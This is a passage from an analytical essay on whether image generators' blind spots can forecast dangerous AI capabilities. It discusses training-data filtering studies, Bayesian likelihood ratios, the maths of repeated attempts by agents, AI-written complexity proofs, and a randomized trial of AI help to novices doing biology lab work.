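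The filtered models may have kept some advantage on the multiple-choice test because they worked out missing facts from ordinary biology, because relevant documents slipped through the filter, or because they picked up on clues in the answer options. Another experiment in the same study supports the last explanation. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing deliberately false biology to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further, but the models' scores often rose. The false documents should not have taught them the right answers, so the researchers suspect that exposure to the subject made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions.

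Filtering also held up much better under further training than safeguards added afterwards. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that suppressing the unwanted knowledge during training, in addition to filtering, made the effect even more durable.

These models were fairly weak. Even the unfiltered one scored only 43% on the multiple-choice test, so there was limited knowledge for filtering to remove. None of the models had been trained further to act as an assistant, and the tests measured only what they could answer directly, without working through a long written argument.

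### Filtering individual words

Removing whole documents leaves relevant sentences behind in other documents, and models can learn from them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 mainly on English text, but the model learned some basic French from French phrases scattered through that text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve closely related biology.

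Rathi and Radford's program classified each token as medical or not. In the most effective version, it replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, and the model was not trained to predict them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters this way, and compared them with models trained on all the data and models trained on data with whole documents removed.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. This was about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the largest model with token filtering, and about 1/30 for the largest model with document filtering. Both effects grew with model size.

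These figures probably overstate the loss of medical knowledge. A model that never trains on predicting medical words will give them low probabilities, even if it has learned something about the subject. Exams are a fairer test. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on two of them. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology, but not in unrelated subjects.

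Most of the medical knowledge that survived document filtering probably came from stray medical words left in the training data. Both methods left plenty of biology in the data, and if the models had mainly been working out medical knowledge from the biology, removing the stray words should not have made so much difference.

Extending the size trend to the largest models would be risky. The filtered models kept improving as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so they fell further behind. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn dangerous capabilities from the few examples that get through the filter. Small labelling errors also made filtering considerably less effective in their experiments. The models that are good at combining separately learned facts, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, are also far more capable than any model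 in these filtering studies.

### Recombinable parts and particular facts

Filtering may have had opposite results for pictures and text because it removed different kinds of material. Many unsafe pictures are arrangements of common things, most of which also appear in safe pictures. Specialist knowledge often consists of particular facts, such as a measurement or an experimental result, that perhaps few other documents imply. None of the filtering studies tested this hypothesis directly. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small number of documents, but not on general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which don't require precise knowledge.

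One can state the hypothesis more exactly using conditional entropy, written H(F | D). This is the uncertainty, in bits, that an ideal reasoner would still have about a missing fact F after reading all the remaining data D. If four answers remain equally likely, then

H(F | D) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits,

and no model can average better than 25% by reasoning from D, however large it is. If H(F | D) is zero, the data imply the fact, and a sufficiently capable model could work it out. The unnamed cities in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment are close to this second case, so a fact is not protected just because it is specific or because it is in text. It is protected if the remaining data do not imply it.

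Friedrich and colleagues' study provides some support for the hypothesis. Weapons or drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures in the original collection, but keeping those pictures raised output in that category only from 2.9% to 3.7%. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe pictures, and output in that category rose more, from 2.7% to 4.5%. A model can learn what a knife looks like from a picture of a kitchen, but safe pictures contain less information about naked bodies. A review of safeguards in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes early evidence that filtering prevents complex harms, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as offensive text, which can be written with ordinary words.

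But the studies also filtered very different amounts of material. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed more than 8% of documents, including a lot of harmless biology, so it removed many of the components of the dangerous knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge itself. Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of pictures in the main experiment and kept pictures of people and kitchen knives. If they had filtered material related to violence as broadly, their model might have produced far fewer violent pictures.

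*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering has worked for whole areas of science and engineering, but not for some niche scientific topics. Removing a niche topic may fail because the rest of the field implies what is missing, or because filters miss more of the material on it.

An experiment with invented facts could separate these possibilities. Researchers could write thousands of documents about imaginary metals, setting half of the melting points by a simple rule based on density and colour and the rest at random. They would withhold the melting points of 100 metals from each group and train models of several sizes on the remaining documents. If the hypothesis is right, sufficiently capable models should predict the missing melting points that follow the rule but stay at chance on the random ones. Because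 the researchers would remove the same amount from each group, the breadth of the filter could not explain the difference. They should also test the models with and without written reasoning, since it made such a large difference on questions that required joining facts.

A similar test would work for pictures. One model would train without any pictures of people wearing saucepans as hats, and another without any pictures of a particular country's flag. If the hypothesis is right, the first model will draw saucepan hats on request, but the second will not draw the flag correctly unless its design is easy to guess or the prompt describes it. If both models succeeded equally often, or both failed, the distinction between the two kinds of gap would be less useful than it seems.

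The hypothesis also predicts that filtering will work less well against cyberattack skills than against specialist biology, because attacking software uses many of the same skills as writing and defending it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Most dangerous capabilities probably combine general skills with particular facts. Withholding one essential fact could then block the whole capability, but only if the model can't infer the fact or get it elsewhere.

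### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model may still be able to use information it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to read and use it. The test was deliberately easy because each abstract contained the answer, so it does not show that the models could have combined information from many papers into a working plan.

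The same problem arises when a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model probably adds little, because a person could use the same search tool. But Casper and colleagues point out that experts are better than other people at searching in their own field, and that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. A filtered model might not know which terms to look for or which of two conflicting papers to trust. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models on long research tasks, with the same search tools, would show how much protection filtering still gives once the missing facts are available.

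### Expert reviews of what is unknown

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider data filtering promising. They also write that the links between training data and the capabilities it produces "are not yet fully understood", and that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

In their August 2026 paper on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, Casper and colleagues ask whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. If so, developers would also need to know how much data this takes, what quality it must be, and how these requirements change with model size. They cite out-of-context reasoning as a reason for concern, but say that no theory can yet predict the capabilities of leading models from their data.

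The two reviews are not fully independent, because Casper, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, contributed to both, and both rely on that study for their more optimistic claims about filtering. Casper and colleagues also mention that researchers found one form of filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a failure like this came from hazardous material that slipped through, a filter that was too narrow, or the model inferring what was removed.

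## Turning a failure into a forecast

Researchers have done little to test the forecasting argument's third premise, that a limit on drawing carries over to other domains and other kinds of model. Even if the premise holds only roughly, a failed picture is useful evidence as long as such failures are more common when a dangerous capability is missing than when it is present. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common they are.

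### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a new language model but not released it. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous capability is coming with it, then learns that the company's latest image generator cannot draw a full wine glass. All the numbers in this example are invented. Say the drawing failure has a probability of 0.6 if the capability is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. By Bayes' rule,

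P(capability | failed picture) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.76 ≈ 16%.

Suppose instead that evaluators test the new model for the capability itself, and it fails. Failure has a probability of 0.1 if the model has the capability, since the evaluators may have prompted it badly, and 0.95 if it doesn't. The forecast falls to 0.02 / 0.78, or about 3%.

| Test | Failure if the capability is coming | Failure if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Forecast after a failure | Forecast after a success |
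|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a full wine glass | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 16% | 33% |
| Direct test of the capability | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 3% | 82% |

The ratios differ because drawing failures have many causes unrelated to the capability. A weak text encoder or a strong default can spoil the drawing of the wine glass, so the probability of failure is similar whether or not the company's language model has the capability. But a model that has the capability will usually pass a good direct test of it.

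By the numbers in the last column, a drawing failure lowers the forecast by 4 points, but a success raises it by 13. A forecaster who found the original wine glass failure reassuring should therefore have found the fix in March 2025 more worrying than the failure had been reassuring.

A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence several times. Ten independent failures with a ratio of 0.75 each would have a combined ratio of 0.056 and lower the forecast to 1.4%, further than the failed direct test did. But clocks, wine glasses and left hands may all go wrong because of the same weak connection between prompt and picture. If so, the tenth failure adds almost no evidence.

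Selection is a problem too. If people try prompts until one fails, the failure shows only that somebody found something the model can't draw. Somebody almost certainly would, whether or not the capability is coming, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should stay near 20%.

### The ratio that nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have measured the real values behind the 0.6 and 0.8. To do so, researchers would need to give the same drawing test to a group of models that turned out to have the capability and a group that didn't. By the usual statistical standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), they would need about 80 models in each group to tell 0.6 from 0.8, but only about five in each to tell 0.1 from 0.95.

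Leading models come from far fewer than 80 independent developers, and models from the same company share data and methods. The language model and the image generator may also be separate systems, so it isn't always clear which picture goes with which capability. And when every generator at a given time fails, as happened for a while with the wine glass, the failure can't be used to distinguish between their makers.

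The results in Cazzaniga do give a much narrower ratio. Eighteen current image models received clock requests both in digits and with a drawing of the dials. With the drawing, 12 of them got all three clocks right in at least seven of nine pictures. Five of those 12 (42%) had failed all nine times with digits, compared with four of the other six (67%), so the likelihood ratio is about 0.63. Learning that a model picked at random from the 18 had failed every time with digits would lower the chance that it was one of the 12 from 67% to 56%.

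The sample is small, the threshold of seven is arbitrary, and the drawing supplies the answer. Still, complete failure with one form of request was only weak evidence of how the same task would go with another form on the same day. Forecasting a dangerous capability from a wine glass test requires a much larger inference.

### Repeated attempts and chained steps

In most drawing tests, a generator receives a prompt and returns a picture, with no chance to revise it. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can look up missing facts, check the result of an attempt and try again. A low success rate on single attempts is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will eventually achieve.

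If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%.

Even a blind spot can give way to this method. A generator that drew clock times at random, and so got about 0.4% of them right, would have an 88% chance of at least one correct picture in 500, and a program that could read clocks would find it. The generator would be no better at following the prompt, but the whole system would usually deliver the right clock. (A generator that always drew 10:10 would still fail.)

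The calculation only works if the attempts are independent. A 1% average could mean that the model succeeds 10% of the time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest. Then 500 attempts would almost certainly solve any problem in that tenth, but the chance of solving a randomly chosen problem would be about 10%, not 99%.

The agent also has to recognize a success. About five of its 500 answers are right, but if it can't tell which, picking one at random is no better than making a single attempt. An imperfect check still helps, but even a small error rate matters a lot when most answers are wrong.

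Chained steps work in the opposite direction. If a task has ten required steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed together only 0.8^10 ≈ 11% of the time. A model can look competent at every part of a procedure and still usually fail at the whole. But this also changes if the agent can check each step and repeat it before going on:

| Situation | Chance of overall success |
|---|---|
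| One attempt with a 1% success rate | 1% |
| 500 such attempts and no way to recognize the right answer | 1% |
| 500 such attempts and a check that wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers | 34% |
| 500 such attempts and a perfect check | 99% |
| Ten steps at 80%, with one try at each | 11% |
| Ten steps at 80%, with up to three tries at each and a perfect check | 92% |

A forecaster needs to know how quickly and cheaply someone can find out that an attempt has failed. Checking is usually easy in software, since a program either gets into a test system or it doesn't. In biology, a check may take days and use up materials, and an error in an early step may not show until much later. Other things being equal, this suggests that repeated attempts will help with cyberattacks sooner than with biological weapons.

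### Proofs and clocks in the same month

In November 2026, Güzelant and colleagues reported that four image generators drew the requested time on a clock in less than 1% of attempts. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s.

The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, called a matrix. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs make shortcuts possible. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the determinant can be computed in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed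 power of the grid's size, n. The conjecture is that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent that efficiently.

Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c. A fixed power n^k equals 2^(k × log n), taking logarithms to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k × log n however large k is. The permanent therefore eventually needs more operations than any fixed power of n allows. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

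These proofs are better evidence than any picture that a model can go beyond its training data, because nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP for it to train on. Their parts may still have been familiar. On a first reading, Aaronson thought both proofs compressed the problem in a difficult step and then finished with diagonalization, a very old technique. That would make them partly a case of compositional generalization, though finding a combination that specialists had missed for over forty years is much harder than drawing a radish in a tutu.

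It is unfair to contrast AI's success in settling VP ≠ VNP with its failure to draw a clock, because the clock study tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other older image models, not the systems that wrote the proofs. Among the current models that Cazzaniga tested, OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone, in all nine pictures on one platform and all 18 on another. Still, one kind of AI model can fail at a task while another kind succeeds extraordinarily at a different one, so it is unsafe to judge AI in general by how well image generators draw clocks.

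In a 2022 article about the P versus NP problem, Fortnow noted that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers. He also thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his papers and verifying the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years. AI's difficulty with multiplication turned out to be a poor guide to its progress in mathematics. He had, however, suggested combining machine learning with symbolic tools, and Lean is one such tool.

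According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 that solved 372 open problems, but the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. A forecaster who had watched the AI attempt one of them, chosen at random, would probably have seen it fail, just before what Fortnow thought might be more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades.

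A low success rate matters less when solving any one of several thousand problems would be valuable and someone can tell which attempts worked. It would also matter less to an attacker who needed a way into any one of several thousand companies. A low success rate matters much more to someone who needs to solve one particular problem.

Lean provides the reliable check in mathematics. Such checking used to take a lot of work. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes several well-known projects that needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. Now AI can write the computer-checkable version as well as the proof. Few other fields have anything comparable. An economic forecast or a laboratory protocol may look convincing but be wrong, and no program can quickly verify it.

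But even when an answer is easy to check, someone or something has to find it first. Fortnow still believes that P versus NP, a much harder relative of VP ≠ VNP, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he advises readers not to expect a solution soon. Aaronson declines to guess whether it will take a day or more than a year.

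### Is there one ability to generalize?

An image generator's blind spot would be much more informative if all failures to generalize had a common cause. Some AI safety researchers think they do. They believe people have a mix of abilities, sometimes called strong generalization, that lets them notice when a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts, find concepts that do fit, and keep pursuing a goal in the meantime. In their view, language models lack this and instead rearrange what they learned from huge amounts of data. They expect new situations to keep producing new failures, even though developers can fix each one with more data or a better set-up. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars, which have needed human oversight because they can't handle every unfamiliar situation.

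As in the argument between Marcus and Alexander, the fact that old failures keep getting fixed and new ones keep being found fits both this view and the opposite one, that models are gradually getting better at everything. Success rates on new problems of fixed difficulty would be better evidence, because they should stay low if this view is right and rise if models are improving at everything.

The AI-written proofs are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that models can't get far beyond their training data in any field. The proofs are consistent with a weaker version, that models can do so only where they have many attempts and a reliable way to check them. Some people who think models don't generalize strongly still expect AI to become very powerful, and to be more dangerous because it will behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

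Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, focuses more on how learning accumulates. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, but people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them new training data. They produced ideas, discarded the bad ones, and built on the rest. Byrnes argues that language models improve mainly because people give them more data and better training, and that a model can't learn to keep learning in this open-ended way just by imitating text. He expects a future kind of AI to learn this way in any field, including economics, philosophy, and mathematics done without proof-checking software.

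That last qualification suggests that successes in mathematics with Lean are not a clear test of his view, because Lean does the discarding that he thinks models can't yet do well for themselves. If he is right, we can learn little from current models' blind spots about when the new kind of AI will arrive, since that would depend on a change in method and not on gradual improvement.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that a long context and good stored memories can provide most of what people hope to get from continually retraining a model. An agent that kept reliable notes could build on its earlier discoveries without any theoretical breakthrough. If notes are enough, a test that starts every task with an empty memory will underestimate what an agent can do after a month's work.

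One could also look for a common cause in test scores. In a simple statistical model, the score of model i on test j is

score = a_j + b_j × g_i + e_ij,

where a_j reflects how easy the test is, g_i is the model's general ability, b_j measures how strongly the test depends on that ability, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to that model on that test. Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is evidence for a common factor g. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so two abilities can rise together over the years without having anything else in common. A stricter test would compare models of the same date and size. Developers also train with popular benchmarks in mind, which can raise many scores at once without an equal gain in general ability.

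The evidence from image generators points more towards e than g. Flux, for example, was excellent at matching colours to objects but very poor at reversed relations. Models from the same company ranged from perfect to hopeless at drawing clocks.

Even a strong common factor would not make a blind spot very informative. If two tests are connected only through that factor, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with it. For example, if general ability correlated at 0.3 with success at drawing full wine glasses and at 0.6 with a dangerous capability, drawing success and the capability would correlate at 0.18. The invented numbers in the worked example already include a connection about this strong, because they imply a correlation of about 0.19 between drawing success and the capability.

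### Testing the capability directly

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 language models with no safety classifiers active. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

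| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction for all three core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |

The difference in the main measure was tiny and could easily be due to chance. AI may have helped with cell culture, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Requiring a chain of tasks also lowered overall success, as the first two rows show. Most people in the AI group could grow cells, but very few completed all three tasks, even with unlimited attempts during the eight weeks. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got sequences and reagents wrong when participants had to choose DNA fragments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

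When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So the trial is more consistent with a modest benefit than with none, and makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely.

We can estimate roughly how strong this result is as evidence because the researchers calculated the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If AI tripled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting the effect and a 27% chance of missing it. If AI made no difference, a trial of this kind would, by the usual standard, find no significant benefit at least 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.27/0.95 = 0.28, which lowers a 20% prior belief in a tripling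 to about 7%.

For a doubling of the odds, the power was only 36%. The ratio is 0.64/0.95 = 0.67, which lowers a 20% belief to 14%, hardly further than the failed wine glass did in the invented example. A direct test is therefore strong evidence only if it is large enough to detect the effect that matters. This one was too small because so few people in either group finished.

Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected AI to more than double the completion rate. They overestimated the rate for both groups, and for the AI group by a factor of five. Growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher, was easier than they thought, while other tasks were harder. If specialists can be this wrong about a trial that is about to begin, a precise forecast based on how image generators draw wine glasses deserves little trust.

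Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, because the participants were novices with four hours of AI training and no specialized biology tools. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image to the model. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. On the other hand, participants didn't face some of the difficulties of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

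In a November 2026 post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the model had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in advance. The probability of 0.1 in the worked example applied to a test of the same model that the forecast was about. If evaluators instead test today's model to forecast what next year's can do, failure is quite likely even if the capability is coming. If the probability of failure is, say, 0.7 when the capability is coming and 0.97 when it isn't, a failed test lowers the forecast only from 20% to 15%. For long-range forecasts, a failed direct test may be little more informative than a failed picture.

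Measuring partial progress can help, because models may improve steadily at the separate steps of a task before their success on the whole task rises sharply. Tracking the steps, as the biology trial did, would give some warning of such a rise, but not of a jump caused by a new design, such as the one that may explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement at joining facts. To detect that kind of jump before release, evaluators have to test each new model itself.

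### A predictor that could work

Blind spots might still be useful if researchers measured what they predict. They would need to train a series of models from scratch on data they know completely. Some models would generate pictures, some text, and some both. The researchers would withhold rare configurations from the pictures and harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities from the text. One stand-in could be a procedure in an invented branch of chemistry, with each step in a different document and no document combining them.

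The withheld items should be at increasing distances from the training data. For pictures, these could be fill levels 5, 10 and 20 percentage points above the highest in training. For procedures, they could be chains of two to ten steps, with separate scores for how obscure each fact is. This would produce a curve showing how success declines with distance, which is much more useful than a single failure. Because training runs with identical data can differ so much, each model would need to be trained with several random seeds.

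Researchers would write the test prompts after training and keep them private, replacing any that they had sent to an outside company. They would also fix the pass mark in advance, since small choices can change the results a lot. In Cazzaniga, stricter limits on the position of the hands lower the success rate for times written in digits from 34% to 19%. Scores also depend on the grader. When Güzelant and colleagues tested their repaired model on 48 clock times that weren't quarter-hours, one automatic reader scored it at 77.6% and the other two at 50.7% and 46.7%. People should therefore grade a random sample of the images.

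The researchers would then retry each failed task with increasingly strong elicitation: rephrased prompts, written reasoning, search tools, stored notes, several hundred attempts with a check, and finally fine-tuning on related examples. They should separate help that contains the answer, such as a drawing of the clock hands, from help that doesn't. They should also record how much effort each success took, because a capability that takes 500 attempts poses a different risk from one that appears on the first try.

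To test whether any of this predicts anything, the researchers would fit their curves to the earlier models and publish forecasts for the next generation before training it. At least one generation should have a new design, since forecasts that only work while the design stays the same will fail when they are most needed. The forecasts also need to allow for outcomes nobody has thought of. In October 2026, Gasarch expected the best known speed for multiplying large matrices to either improve again or stand for a while. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that someone might prove it optimal. OpenAI did so within five weeks.

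The Brier score is one way to score the forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the worked example, a forecaster who always said 20% would expect to score 0.160. Using the wine glass test would lower the expected score to 0.154, and using the direct test would lower it to 0.052.

The researchers would compare the forecasts with real results twice, once using the blind-spot scores and once using only the model's size, date and ordinary benchmark results. They would also check whether the forecasts were calibrated. If the blind-spot scores didn't improve forecasts of harmless stand-in capabilities in models whose training data the researchers had chosen, there would be no good reason to use them to forecast dangerous capabilities in commercial models.
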